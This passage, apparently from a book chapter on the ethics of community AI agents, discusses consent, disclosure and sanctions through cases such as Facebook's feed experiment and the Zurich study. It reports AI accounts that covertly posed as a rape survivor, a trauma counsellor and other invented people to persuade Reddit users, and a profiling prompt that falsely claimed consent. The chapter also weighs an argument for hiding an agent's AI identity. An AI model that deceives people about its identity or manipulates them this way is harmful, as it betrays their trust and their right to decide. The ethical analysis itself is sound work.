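Asking all 73,136 users for consent would still have left out the owners of the 400 accounts, who lost part of their audience, and those accounts' other followers. When the researchers checked 50 eligible users by hand, only about 80% had clearly engaged in ethnic hatred. Few people will feel sorry for those who had, but an agent that misjudged people as often as this would also make some innocent people lose their audience without knowing why.

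### Facebook's emotional contagion study

For one week in January 2012, Facebook altered what 689,003 people saw in their News Feed, the stream of friends' posts on its main page. Software classified a post as positive or negative if it contained at least one word from a standard list. Facebook hid some of the positive posts from one group of users and some of the negative posts from another. Each such post had a 10% to 90% chance of being left out, depending on the user, but stayed visible on the friend's own page.

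Kramer, Guillory and Hancock published the results in June 2014 as *Experimental Evidence of Massive-Scale Emotional Contagion through Social Networks*. People who saw fewer positive posts wrote slightly fewer positive words and slightly more negative ones, and hiding negative posts had the opposite effect. The differences were about one word in a thousand.

The paper claimed that users had given informed consent by accepting Facebook's data policy when they joined. This claim is hard to take seriously, since Forbes reported that the policy did not mention research at the time of the experiment and that Facebook added it four months later. Users also could not withdraw from an experiment they didn't know about. The experiment affected people who were not subjects of the study too, because hiding their posts from friends reduced their audience.

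No ethics committee had considered any of this. Cornell University, where Hancock worked, decided that the study did not need its review because Facebook had collected the data. As a private company, Facebook did not have to follow the Common Rule, the US regulations for research on people. The journal published an expression of concern but did not retract the paper, and Kramer apologised for the way the paper had described the research and for the anxiety it had caused.

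The bioethicist Michelle Meyer defended the experiment by arguing that Facebook was already filtering everyone's feed without knowing how this affected them. In a 2019 paper, Meyer and colleagues found that people often object more to a randomised comparison of two policies than to imposing either policy on everybody. Her argument has some merit. An owner who switches on an agent for a whole building will probably attract less criticism than one who tests it on half the residents, although the test is more responsible. But this argument for running experiments doesn't justify keeping them secret.

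Half of the experiment could also be described as a prosocial intervention. Hiding negative posts made people write slightly more cheerfully, and a platform that wanted a kinder network could hide them permanently and make the same claim that everybody had agreed to it.

### Guidelines for bots in experiments

Two years later, Krafft, Macy and Pentland (2016), in *Bots as Virtual Confederates*, proposed guidelines for researchers who want to use bots as *confederates*, the actors whom psychologists plant among the subjects of an experiment. They expected that many such experiments would be possible only without informed consent. The Common Rule allows this when consent is difficult to obtain and the risk is minimal, meaning no greater than people ordinarily meet in daily life. Krafft and colleagues therefore recommend the following:

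- Use bots only in communities that already have them, and make the bots behave like ordinary users.
- Take steps to prevent harm, such as filtering out offensive content, not persistently targeting particular people and avoiding explicit deception.
- Weigh the benefits and harms for the particular site, and consult people who know it.

They also advise researchers to follow a site's terms of service unless breaking them is the only way to answer the question, the benefits outweigh the harm, and an ethics board has approved the breach.

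These rules are sensible, but the test of ordinary behaviour depends on how bad a community already is. It allows research bots on a forum full of spam bots, but not on one that has worked hard to keep bots out. As bots spread, researchers can use them in more places without anyone's agreement. Krafft and colleagues mention a stricter rule that seems better, under which researchers could use bots only where people know that bots are present. They also admit that they designed their guidelines to satisfy current review boards, and that these guidelines would not meet the strictest reading of respect for persons.

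They also wondered whether people had objected to the 2014 study partly because Facebook itself was involved. If so, the public might more easily tolerate bots run by outsiders, but the next major case suggests that it would not.

### The Zurich accounts on r/changemyview

r/changemyview is a Reddit forum with 3.8 million members where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. They award a "delta" to anyone who changes their mind. The forum's rules forbid undisclosed AI content. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly ran AI accounts there to test how persuasive language models were.

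*How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) describes how language models wrote 16 possible replies to each post, another model picked the best in a tournament, and the winning reply was posted after a random delay. Some replies were generic, some came from a model trained on comments that had earned deltas, and others were personalised. For the personalised replies, a separate model first guessed the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their past posts.

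The accounts posted 1,783 comments over about four months and earned 137 deltas, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*. The researchers' draft reported success rates of 18% for personalised replies and 17% for generic ones, against about 3% for human users. These rates must exclude many of the comments, since 137 deltas from 1,783 comments is under 8%. Profiling people, the most intrusive part of the study, seems to have added almost nothing to the success rate.

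Many of the comments used invented identities. One account claimed to be a male survivor of statutory rape, as 404 Media reported in *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*. Others posed as a trauma counsellor, a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter and a former surrogate mother. Jaidka and Ahmed examined 1,532 of the comments and found that 42.9% claimed some personal identity. The researchers had said they checked every comment by hand for harm before it was posted.

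The instructions for the profiling model falsely stated that the users had "provided informed consent" and told the model that it need not worry about ethics or privacy, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*.

Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* reports that the researchers applied to an ethics committee in April 2024 with a plan for four studies on reducing political polarisation, one of them in online forums. The committee called that study "exceptionally challenging" and told the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. Its advice was not binding. According to the moderators, the researchers later switched from values-based arguments to personalised ones without consulting the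 committee again.

The researchers told the moderators about the experiment on 17 March 2025, after it had ended. The moderators complained to the university and asked for an apology, a review of how the study had been approved, a rule requiring researchers to get moderators' permission, and help in preventing publication. The university replied that it had formally warned the lead researcher but could not forbid publication. It also considered the risks minimal and the findings too important to suppress.

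The moderators told the forum's members about the experiment on 26 April in a post titled *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* (CMV Mod Team, 2025). Within days, Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and announced formal legal demands. Reddit banned the accounts used in the experiment. The researchers apologised, decided not to publish and stopped using the data.

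### Whether the researchers had a defence

The researchers argued that the study had to be covert. Ho (2025), in *Reddit slams 'unethical experiment' that deployed secret AI bots in forum*, quotes their view that experiments with consent "lack ecological validity", meaning they do not resemble real life. People who know they are in a study may be on their guard, unlike the targets of a real propaganda campaign. The researchers also thought AI persuasion was dangerous enough to justify breaking the forum's rules.

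This is a reasonable argument for not warning individual users, but it doesn't justify not telling the moderators, who could have known about the study without the users knowing. The moderators say they would have refused. That would have made this study impossible on this forum, but researchers can't call consent impractical just because they expect the answer to be no.

Covert persuasion is also compatible with more consent than the researchers allowed. The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had tested its models on a downloaded copy of the forum. Such a test can't show how people respond in a live conversation, but a later experiment used live conversations and still asked for consent. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), people agreed to take part after the researchers told them, among other things, that they might meet persuasive information.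 A chatbot then covertly tried to change their political views. These people knew they were talking to a chatbot, so the experiment does not replace one in which an AI poses as a stranger. But it shows that people can agree to covert influence in general without learning when it will happen.

A better argument for the researchers is that people use the forum to ask others to change their minds, so they cannot complain about meeting a strong counterargument. But these users had asked for arguments from people, under rules that excluded AI, and someone arguing about sexual violence will reasonably give extra weight to a survivor's account.

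The researchers also considered the harm negligible. After Reddit hid the posts of 21 of their 34 accounts, the other 13 together posted about 10 to 15 of the forum's 7,000 comments a day. But readers couldn't tell which comments these were. Sarah Gilbert of Cornell University asked whether people would still trust that they were not talking to bots, and whether the forum could serve its purpose if they didn't, as reported in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*. The information scientist Casey Fiesler called the study one of the worst violations of research ethics she had seen. The moderators argued that an experiment on a community affects the community as well as the individuals in it. Asking each user for consent would not have addressed this, because members who never encountered one of the accounts also lost some trust.

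It is hard to say how much lasting damage the study did. Angry comments are evidence of distress, but nobody seems to have measured trust on the forum before and after. The researchers used people's time and personal histories under false pretences, which would have been wrong even if it had caused no lasting damage and nobody had ever found out.

The University of Zurich promised stricter review and coordination with online communities, but its current rules only partly fulfil that promise. *Checkliste für die Selbstbeurteilung von Studien auf ethische Unbedenklichkeit* (2026), the university's self-assessment form for researchers, asks whether a study might conflict with the norms of an online platform. If the answer is yes, applying to the ethics committee is "recommended". Researchers don't always have to follow local rules, but they must justify any departure.

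The faculty also still accepts group applications, which the moderators had criticised because researchers can submit them before settling the details. The University of Zurich's guide for applicants, *Wegeleitung für Ethik-Anträge an die Ethikkommission der Philosophischen Fakultät* (2025), requires a new application for a change of plan only if the change turns a "no" on the checklist into a "yes". Researchers planning a covert study would already have answered "yes" to the questions about unknowing participants and deception, so they could perhaps still switch to personalised arguments without going back to the committee.

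### Ways of asking

The owner of the residents' app has more options than asking everybody or asking nobody:

| Option | What it secures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Individual opt-in | Clear agreement from everyone the agent contacts | People who refuse but feel the effects through others |
| Notice with an opt-out | A way for objectors to stop direct contact | People who never read the notice |
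| Permission from moderators, or a vote | Respect for the community's own rules | Members who disagree with the moderators or the majority |
| Consultation | Members' knowledge, and a chance to change the plan | Agreement from each individual |
| Debriefing afterwards | The truth, and sometimes control over one's data | Any chance to refuse beforehand |
| Waiver by an ethics committee | A check by people who don't run the study | Agreement from anybody affected |

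Individual opt-in is the only option that respects each person's own decision, but it may mostly attract people who don't need the agent. Residents who sign up for reminders about borrowed tools are probably the ones who already return them. An opt-out reaches more of the others, mostly because people don't get round to refusing. Under Zurich's guide, this does not count as consent in online studies, where participants must actively click on a declaration rather than merely continue. An opt-out is still useful for something as mild as a weekly post of the rules, as long as the owner doesn't report everyone's silence as approval.

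Asking moderators for permission addresses harm to the community, which individual consent misses. In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), the Swiss bioethicist Samia Hurst compares an online forum to a school, where researchers ask the administration before they start. The comparison also shows the limit of such permission, because a head teacher can let researchers in but can't consent for every pupil. Reddit's moderators are volunteers whom members generally did not elect, and a landlord has even less claim to speak for tenants. A vote represents members better, though it leaves a minority living with an agent they voted against. It seems fair for a majority to decide what happens in a shared group chat, but not to let the agent read a dissenter's messages.

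Asking permission does not necessarily prevent research. A moderator of r/changemyview told Retraction Watch that the forum is happy to help researchers who contact it beforehand, and pointed to a list of studies it had taken part in.

J. Nathan Matias's research on online communities shows how much researchers can learn by working with those communities. Matias and Mou describe the method in *CivilServant* (2018), named after their software. Moderators help choose the question and design the experiment, the software runs it, and the researchers bring the results back to the community for discussion. In an earlier paper, Keegan and Matias argued that researchers should weigh the risks and benefits for the community as a party in its own right.

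Matias reported the best-known of these experiments, run on r/science, a Reddit forum that then had 13 million subscribers, in *Preventing harassment and increasing group participation through social norms in 2,190 online science discussions* (2019). Software pinned a message stating the community's rules to the top of discussions it chose at random. Newcomers in those discussions were over 8 percentage points more likely to follow the rules, and the number of newcomers who took part rose by 70% on average. Both effects matter because fear of harassment can keep people from joining.

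An effect of 8 points is large compared with the 1.4 points that government nudge units achieved on average. Part of the reason may be that r/science enforced its rules strictly, so the message told newcomers something they needed to know. The moderators who decided which comments broke the rules could also see which discussions carried the message, and this might have affected their decisions. Still, the experiment was randomised, ran on a real platform and measured real behaviour, and the researcher did not have to deceive anyone or hide it from the moderators.

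Consultation is not individual consent, however. The newcomers had no say in designing a trial that took place before they arrived. This seems acceptable for a public message that states the actual rules, but much less so for an agent that studied each newcomer and wrote to them privately. Consultation also requires people who can speak for the community, and a new housing block may have none.

Debriefing, which tells people what happened once a study is over, works best when the researchers know exactly who took part. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), participants agreed beforehand to see information that might be inaccurate, and everyone whom the AI had argued into a conspiracy theory went through a correction before leaving. On a public forum, many people who read a bot's comment never reply, so nobody can find them afterwards. In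 the Zurich case, most members learned the truth from the moderators, more than five weeks after the researchers had told the moderators.

Zurich's guide requires researchers who collect data covertly to get written consent before using it, and Hurst thinks people should be able to withdraw their data. This gives people control over the results, but it can't undo the effects of the influence, such as a quarrel a resident has already had with Tom.

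Finally, an ethics committee can waive consent. Sen and colleagues set out the conditions in the US regulations: the risk must be minimal, the waiver must not harm people's rights or welfare, the research must be impracticable without the waiver, and the researchers should inform people afterwards where appropriate. The Matias experiment fits these conditions well, but the Zurich study fits at least the first two poorly, since a fake trauma counsellor is not an ordinary risk of daily life. Hurst admits that she might not have foreseen this if she had been on the committee. A committee can judge only the research plan, and a language model may do things the plan doesn't include.

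A waiver also wouldn't help the owner of the residents' app, who is running a service and has no ethics committee to ask. Facebook was in the same position when it ran its experiment. The owner could partly make up for this by letting residents vote on the agent, with paper ballots for those who don't use the app, and by limiting the agent to posts in the shared chat at first. Private messages should be opt-in. The agent should also need a borrower's agreement before it passes on anything about them, and Tom would probably refuse. If he did, the agent could still remind a lender that he has her drill, which she already knows, but it couldn't tell her about the ladder he borrowed from somebody else.

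## Deciding what people must be told

Whether residents vote on the agent or opt in one by one, they can agree only to what they know about. The obvious thing to tell them is that the agent is a program, and most experiments and laws on disclosure concern this fact alone. But residents might want to know at least four things:

| What the owner discloses | Example |
|---|---|
| That an agent is present | "These reminders come from a computer program." |
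| What it is trying to achieve | "Its job is to get borrowed tools back to their owners within a week." |
| How it works | "It checks the loan dates in the app and writes to anyone who is late." |
| Who runs it | "It belongs to the housing company." |

An agent's owner can disclose one fact about it and hide others. Suppose a prompt labelled "AI" offers to take Tom off a neighbour's lending list. The lender then knows that no neighbour wrote it. She still doesn't know that the agent searches for borrowers to exclude, that it chooses them only by loan dates, or that it belongs to a company that would like Tom to move out. The label may even make her less careful, if she assumes that a program has no reason to be unfair.

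If she knew the agent's aim, she could discount what it tells her, as she would a salesman's claims. If she and Tom knew how it works, they could spot its mistakes. If they knew who runs it, they could work out whose interests it might serve and where to complain. Knowing only that an agent is present would be much less useful, but deployers have most reason to hide its presence because of the machine penalty.

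### A label in a game for two

Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019), in *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation*, measured how much less people cooperate when told that their partner is a machine. They had 698 people play at least 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. About half played against another person, and the rest played against S++, a program that learns as it plays. S++ rewards cooperation, forgives occasional defections and punishes prolonged ones.

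The researchers told some people the truth about their partner and lied to the others:

| | Told the partner was human | Told the partner was a bot |
|---|---|---|
| Partner was human | 170 people | 180 people |
| Partner was a bot | 160 people | 188 people |

This design separates the effect of the program's behaviour from the effect of what people believed it was. People cooperated 46% of the time with the program and 41% of the time with a human, mostly because cooperation between humans declined over the game while the program kept it steady. But people who knew they were playing with a program cooperated about ten percentage points less, which eliminated its advantage. For much of the game, a program that people knew to be a program did worse than a partner they knew to be human.

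The label made no clear difference in the first round. In the second and third rounds, people were less likely to cooperate with a supposed bot than with a supposed human who had made the same choices. Yasseri and colleagues suggest this may be because people expect a machine to cooperate but feel less obliged to return the favour.

Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues also tried a remedy, telling another 190 people that their partner was a bot but that people do better when they treat it like a human. These people behaved much like those who had received no such advice.

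However, the program itself may have caused some of the penalty. S++ keeps an estimate of how much it can expect to earn, and becomes less likely to seek mutual cooperation as that estimate falls. People defected more when they knew they were facing a bot, which lowered the estimate further. A program that was slower to give up on cooperation might therefore lose less when people are told it is a bot, though the experiment didn't test one. The sessions also took place in late 2017 and early 2018, when few people had much experience of talking to machines.

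### A label in a group

*Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation* (Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut, 2026) reports a very different result from a public goods game and draws a fairly cautious conclusion from it. The researchers analysed data from 236 people who played ten rounds in groups of three people and one bot. In each round, every player had 100 tokens and chose how many to put into a common pot, which the game multiplied by 1.5 and split four ways, so a player got back 0.375 of each token they put in. The bot put in everything, put in nothing, or matched the group's average from the previous round. The researchers told about half the people that the fourth player was human and the rest that it was an AI.

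Contributions started at roughly 40 to 50 tokens and fell to between 30 and 40, whatever the label. The estimated difference between labels was 0.4 tokens, and a statistical test ruled out a difference of more than 5 in either direction. That limit is a bit less secure than it looks because the analysis treats members of the same group as independent and adjusts for what people gave in the previous round, which could hide part of an effect that builds up over time. Still, there was no sign of a penalty close to ten points.

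But whether the bot contributed everything or nothing also made no significant difference to how much people gave. Players saw only the group's total, so they couldn't tell who had given what. The experiment therefore suggests that labelling an agent does little to reduce its influence when nobody can single it out, but such an agent may not have much influence to begin with.

### A label in a negotiation

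Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri's *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (2026) used a game designed to let players single someone out. Groups of three had up to two minutes to divide 12 points, and a split took effect once at least two players had agreed on it for ten seconds, so two players could leave the third with nothing. The groups kept the same members for ten rounds, and the analysis covered 2,234 people. Each player saw the other two labelled as human or AI. All the players were human and none knew their own label, so any difference in earnings between those labelled human and those labelled AI came from how others treated them.

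In groups with both labels, players labelled as AI earned £0.73 a round on average and those labelled as human earned £0.88, a gap of about 18%. When players labelled as human faced one opponent with each label, they opened by offering 3.3 points to the one labelled as human and 2.4 to the one labelled as AI. Players labelled as AI were also more likely to be left out of the final deal, but most of the gap came from worse terms in the deals they did join. The gap hardly changed over the ten rounds.

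The researchers told some groups that the AI players acted independently and told others that the AI players acted for a human, who would presumably bear the loss. The gap was £0.16 when the AI acted independently and £0.15 when it acted for a human. The data don't rule out a modest difference, but they provide little evidence that people were kinder to an AI acting for a human.

This matters if each resident has a separate agent. When the agents negotiate over who gets the courtyard on Saturday, a resident whose agent discloses that it is an AI may have to settle for Tuesday. Residents who negotiate in person would then have an advantage, and everyone with an agent would be tempted to hide that it is an AI.

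### Why the results differ

| Study | What players could see | Could they treat the labelled player differently? | Effect of the AI label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues | The partner's every choice | Yes | About 10 points less cooperation |
| Mutzner and colleagues | Only the group's total | No | None detected |
| Godazgar and colleagues | Each player's offers | Yes | About 18% lower earnings |

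The most likely explanation is that people penalise a machine when they can do so without hurting anyone else. In the group game, a player who held back tokens to spite the bot would also have cost two humans money. In the other two games, a defection or a low offer affected only one partner. The games also differed in other ways, such as how many of the players were supposedly machines, so this explanation is not proven.

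Whether the agent requests anything for itself also matters. *A new sociology of humans and machines* (2024), a review of the field, reports that covert bots that always cooperate can increase cooperation, while groups with identifiable bots did no better than groups of humans. In one experiment where people knew the network contained bots but not which players were bots, cooperation rose slightly among the bots' direct neighbours but not significantly across the whole network. Yet Shirado and Christakis's identified agents, which requested nothing for themselves, worked about as well as hidden ones.

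The owner can therefore expect a label to make the agent only slightly less effective if it posts rules or passes on facts that residents can check. The label will probably reduce its effectiveness more if the agent asks for favours, bargains, or relies on people wanting to repay its help.

### Announcing a nudge

Several experiments have tested whether an influence still works when people are also told what it is for and how it works. In *Warning: You Are About to Be Nudged* (2015), Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues asked people to fill in a hypothetical form, with some options already selected, about the medical care they would want if they became too ill to decide. These defaults still affected people's choices when the researchers told them about the defaults, either before they chose or afterwards with a chance to change their answers.

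In *Can Nudges Be Transparent and Yet Effective?* (2018), Bruns, Kantorowicz-Reznichenko and colleagues studied a more clearly prosocial behaviour, giving money to climate protection. Suggesting a default contribution increased what people gave. They told some participants that the default might influence them, others its purpose, and others both. None of these disclosures significantly changed the effect.

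These results are encouraging, but they concern defaults, which work partly because people don't bother to change them. Telling people about a default doesn't remove that inertia. An explanation could do more to reduce an agent's influence if the agent relies on sympathy or on seeming spontaneous. It would have little effect on a reminder to return a drill, because the reminder's purpose is already plain.

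### Covert and open argument

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, by Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, seems at first to show that open persuasion works far better than covert persuasion. The researchers gave 3,160 people a general-purpose chatbot for eight weeks. Some people's chatbots covertly argued against their views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Others used an ordinary chatbot and then had one conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view. The covert campaign moved support by about 1 percentage point, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the open conversation moved it by 21 points.

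All these people knew they were using an AI, so the study does not measure the machine penalty. It is a good example of an agent disclosing its presence but not its aim.

But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of openness, because the open conversation also exposed people to far more persuasion. The covert chatbot could mention basic income at most once in a relevant conversation, and only in passing. After five weeks, only a third of that group had come across the subject. The researchers then added an economics news story and suggested topics to everyone's app, but 40% still never came across it. The open conversation was entirely about basic income, and people gave their opinions immediately afterwards.

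Exposure explains only part of the gap. On the researchers' main scale, the covert campaign moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations and the open conversation by 0.36. If the covert campaign affected only the 60% who came across the subject, its effect on them was 0.034 ÷ 0.6, or about 0.06, roughly a sixth of the open conversation's effect. The rest of the gap may come from the difference between a passing remark and a whole conversation.

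An earlier test in the same project supports this. The researchers paid people to discuss social media with the chatbot, which was instructed to be positive in some cases and balanced in others. The positive version shifted opinion by 0.17 standard deviations, and 0.10 remained three weeks later. So a chatbot's undeclared slant can influence people once they are discussing the subject.

The study does show that secrecy has drawbacks. An agent that must not arouse suspicion has to wait for an opening and keep its remarks short. If the owner wants residents to consider a tool-sharing scheme, an agent that proposes the scheme openly can explain how it works and answer questions, which an agent dropping hints can't do.

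### Whether a good cause could justify concealment

Concealing that the agent is an AI will still sometimes work better. Suppose that during a heatwave the agent asks residents to check on frail neighbours, and ten more in every hundred agree if they think a neighbour is asking. The penalty for disclosure in the 2019 experiment was about that size. One of those ten extra visits might save a life, and it seems overscrupulous to let someone die so that the agent can be labelled as an AI.

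Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues take this kind of argument seriously. If people know that they cooperate less with machines that disclose what they are, and value the lost cooperation enough, they might accept some deception. A machine can't ask permission to pass as human without revealing that it is a machine, so people would have to agree on a general policy in advance. They compare this to orchestras that audition musicians behind a screen so that prejudice doesn't affect the choice.

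The comparison with blind auditions is weaker than it looks, because jurors know there is a screen, and the screen protects musicians who have a claim to fair treatment. The researchers acknowledge that a machine has no such claim. They also accept that hiding the machine may conflict with people's dignity and the respect owed to them, and that the people who would be deceived should decide whether to allow it.

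The objection from respect is that residents are entitled to decide whom they do favours for, and a false identity takes that decision away. This objection is weaker than usual in the heatwave example, since the frail neighbour is real and most residents would be glad they went. But the example supports using a false identity only if nobody else can ask residents to help. If the caretaker can knock on doors, or the neighbour's daughter can post in the chat, the agent doesn't need to pose as an invented person. Anyone defending concealment has to show that the benefit requires the lie, not just the agent's involvement.

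If the owner announced that some accounts in the chat may be programs without saying which, residents would have reason to doubt every request, including those from real neighbours. In the 2019 experiment, people cooperated less with humans they believed to be bots, so this suspicion could spread the machine penalty to the humans in the building. If the owner avoids this by keeping the use of hidden agents secret, the policy fails the test of being something the owner would defend in public.

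Finally, people may find out that the agent's identity was hidden. Suppose hiding it brings ten more favours a month than a labelled agent would, and there is a one-in-ten chance each month that somebody discovers the truth. The secret will last ten months on average and bring 100 extra favours. If residents then no longer trust what they read in the chat, and do each other 20 fewer favours a month for a year, the building loses 240 favours. These numbers are invented, but a deployer should make this comparison, counting only the benefits that a labelled agent could not have achieved.

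The ethicist Brent Mittelstadt, quoted by Nature Middle East (2019), favours a right to know in most situations, or at least wherever an interaction could cause material or psychological harm. The broader right seems better for an agent that stays in a community, since its deployer can't tell in advance which conversations could cause harm. Withholding the information is easier to defend in a short experiment whose participants have agreed that they may be deceived.

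### What European law requires

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. Its first paragraph requires *providers* to design their AI systems so that people know they are interacting with an AI, unless this is obvious. A provider is anyone who develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under their own name. A housing company that builds an agent and runs it under its own name is therefore a provider as well as a deployer.

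The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) set out four conditions for this duty:

- The program is an AI system. This excludes simple automatic replies, such as out-of-office emails and "rule-based quick message answers".
- Its purpose includes a two-way exchange of information or actions with people. The program may be the one to start the exchange.
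- The exchange is direct. If a caretaker properly reviews an AI's drafts and sends them to residents himself, the duty doesn't apply.
- The other party is a human being and not just another program.

The Commission lists AI bots on social networks among its examples. It also expects AI agents to disclose on whose behalf they are acting. The guidelines cover two of the four things residents might want to know, that an agent is present and who is behind it. But Article 50(1) does not require any explanation of the agent's aims or methods.

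The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what Article 50 means. The Commission published the text on 20 July 2026, but said in *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026) that it would formally adopt the guidelines only when the translations were ready. The Commission's web page, *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), now describes the guidelines as adopted and provides them in the other official languages.

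Few deployers of prosocial agents will be able to rely on the "obvious" exception. It applies only if a reasonably well-informed, observant and careful member of the likely audience would have almost no doubt that they were dealing with an AI. The exception might cover a coding assistant that only professional programmers can use. It doesn't cover a system open to the general public if that includes children, elderly people or others for whom the AI is less obvious, and most blocks of flats have both children and elderly residents. The Commission also points out that people who know chatbots exist may still fail to recognise one.

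### A language model and a script under the same law

Anna, the language model posing as a tenant in flat 12, clearly needs a label under these rules. The owner would have to tell each resident that she is an AI by their first exchange, and Anna would have to say so whenever someone asked. A line in the app's terms and conditions would not be enough, and neither would a vague name such as "assistant". *Interactive AI systems that interact directly with individuals*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives "I am a digital assistant" as an example of an inadequate notice. If Anna chats regularly with lonely or elderly residents, one notice is probably too few, because the Commission expects reminders where people are vulnerable or may become attached.

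A script that sends a fixed message on the eighth day of a loan probably needs no label, since it is not an AI system as the Commission defines the term. The same is probably true of most of the agents in Shirado and Christakis's experiments, which followed a few written rules. Omitting the label is reasonable for an out-of-office reply, but less so for a script that uses the name Anna and complains about missing tools. Residents could receive the same sentence from a script and from a language model, but would have the right to be told only about the language model.

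Article 50 may also not require anyone to disclose an agent's suggestions about whom to connect with, though these were among the most effective interventions in the experiments. The Commission places AI recommender systems outside Article 50(1) because they don't normally have an exchange with the user. An agent that silently reorders the list of lenders so that Tom's requests reach fewer people may count as a recommender system, even if it learned to do this with a neural network. A separate EU law, the Digital Services Act, does require online platforms to explain the main factors behind such rankings.

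The duty in Article 50(1) does not cover Tom if the agent only writes to other people about him, because it applies to people who interact with the system. Data protection law may give him a right to information, since the agent uses his loan records, but that is a separate duty with its own conditions.

Researchers have more freedom, because the AI Act excludes systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research. The Commission gives the example of a study on whether people can tell an AI from a human in conversation. A covert study like the one in Zurich might therefore escape Article 50 if researchers ran it in the EU, although research ethics and data protection rules would still apply. The owner can't use this exclusion by calling the first three months a pilot, because an agent that also provides a service isn't there solely for research. A separate exclusion for testing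 products before launch doesn't cover tests in real-world conditions.

Under Article 50(4), a deployer must also label AI-generated text that it publishes to inform the public on matters of public interest, such as health or the environment. This rule would normally cover an agent's posts about vaccination on a large public forum, but posting in a small, closed group chat doesn't count as publication. The deployer can omit the label if a person has properly reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. That exception doesn't apply to the separate duty to disclose an agent that chats with people.

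### California's narrower rule

California passed a law on bots in 2018, before the AI Act. As enacted, it defines a bot as an online account whose actions or posts are all, or nearly all, automated, which covers accounts run by either scripts or language models. The law forbids using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to deceive them about the content of a message, but only if the aim is to sell something or influence a vote in an election. A deployer who clearly discloses the bot is not liable.

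The two laws therefore leave out different agents. Suppose each of these programs poses as a neighbour:

| Hidden agent | EU, Article 50(1) | California, 2018 law |
|---|---|---|
| Language model that gets tools returned | Must disclose that it is an AI | No duty |
| Language model that deceives tenants to sell insurance | Must disclose that it is an AI | Must disclose that it is a bot |
| Script that gets tools returned | Probably no duty | No duty |
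| Script that deceives tenants to sell insurance | Probably no duty, though consumer law may apply | Must disclose that it is a bot |

California's law is close to useless for prosocial agents. It is aimed at people with something to sell or an election to win, so it doesn't cover a deployer who wants neighbours to be kinder. The EU's rule is better because good intentions don't exempt anyone, but it would be better still if it covered scripted bots that pose as people.

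### What the owner should tell the residents

Complying with either law would leave residents knowing less than they need to, but the owner can easily tell them more. They could put a card by the lift, where people who don't use the app will also see it, and pin the same text to the group chat. The text should give the agent's purpose, the information it uses, whether it writes to some residents about others, and the name of a person to complain to. Every message from the agent should also carry a label, regardless of whether a script or a language model wrote it, because some people join the chat late and others forget what they read by the lift.

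How much to explain about the method depends on the agent. If the agent is a script, its owner can publish all of its rules. Nobody can do that for a language model, but the owner can publish its instructions and what it is forbidden to do, and tell residents if it adapts its wording to each of them.

One objection to publishing the rules is that people will exploit them. This is a serious problem for a program that detects fraud, but much less of a problem here. A borrower who knows that the reminder goes out on the eighth day may keep the drill for seven days, which is what the residents agreed to.

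## Limiting punishment and exclusion by agents

Some borrowers will ignore every reminder. Suppose Tom has read the card by the lift and received three messages, but still has the drill after a month. The owner could let the agent rebuke him in the group chat, suspend his borrowing or advise his neighbours to stop lending to him. These sanctions need tighter limits than reminders do, because an innocent person can ignore a mistaken reminder but not a mistaken suspension.

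### Why sanctions work, and when they backfire

The best-known evidence for sanctions comes from the economists Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter. In *Altruistic punishment in humans* (2002), groups of four played a public goods game in which each player started with 20 money units. Every unit a player contributed gave 0.4 units to each of the four, so a player earned 12 more units by keeping all 20 than by contributing them. After seeing the others' contributions, players could pay one unit to take three away from any other player. The groups changed after every round, so punishers gained nothing if the players they punished contributed more later.

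In Fehr and Gächter's experiment, most players paid to punish someone at least once, which purely selfish players would never have done. They usually punished someone who had contributed less than average, and contributions rose. When players had no way to punish, cooperation broke down. Free riders made people angry, and Fehr and Gächter think this anger drives the punishment.

The group's three other members need to spend only four units between them to remove the 12 that a free rider gained. But the group then loses 16 units in total, so punishment makes up for that loss only if the threat of it soon makes it unnecessary.

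Some people also punish players who cooperate. *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter, 2008) compared public goods experiments run with 16 pools of participants around the world. In some pools people punished only low contributors, but in others they punished high contributors just as much, and in some this cancelled the gain in cooperation from punishment. Punishment of high contributors was more common in countries with weak norms of civic cooperation and a weak rule of law.

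An agent that acts on complaints could be used to punish people for being generous. If four residents resent a neighbour whose generosity makes them look stingy, they can all report her, and an agent that counts complaints will suspend her. The agent should therefore act only when someone breaks a rule that the residents have agreed on, for example when a loan is overdue.

People also care why someone is punishing them. *Norm-Signalling Punishment* (Nosenzo, Xiao and Xue, 2022) tested this with 883 people in groups of three. One player chose between a communal project that paid everyone £8 and an exclusive one that paid £12 to two players, including the chooser, and £6 to the third. Before the choice, another player could attach a £2 fee to the exclusive project, payable by each of the two who gained from it. Even with the fee, the chooser earned £10 from the exclusive project, compared with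 £8 from the communal one, so the fee could change behaviour only by sending a message.

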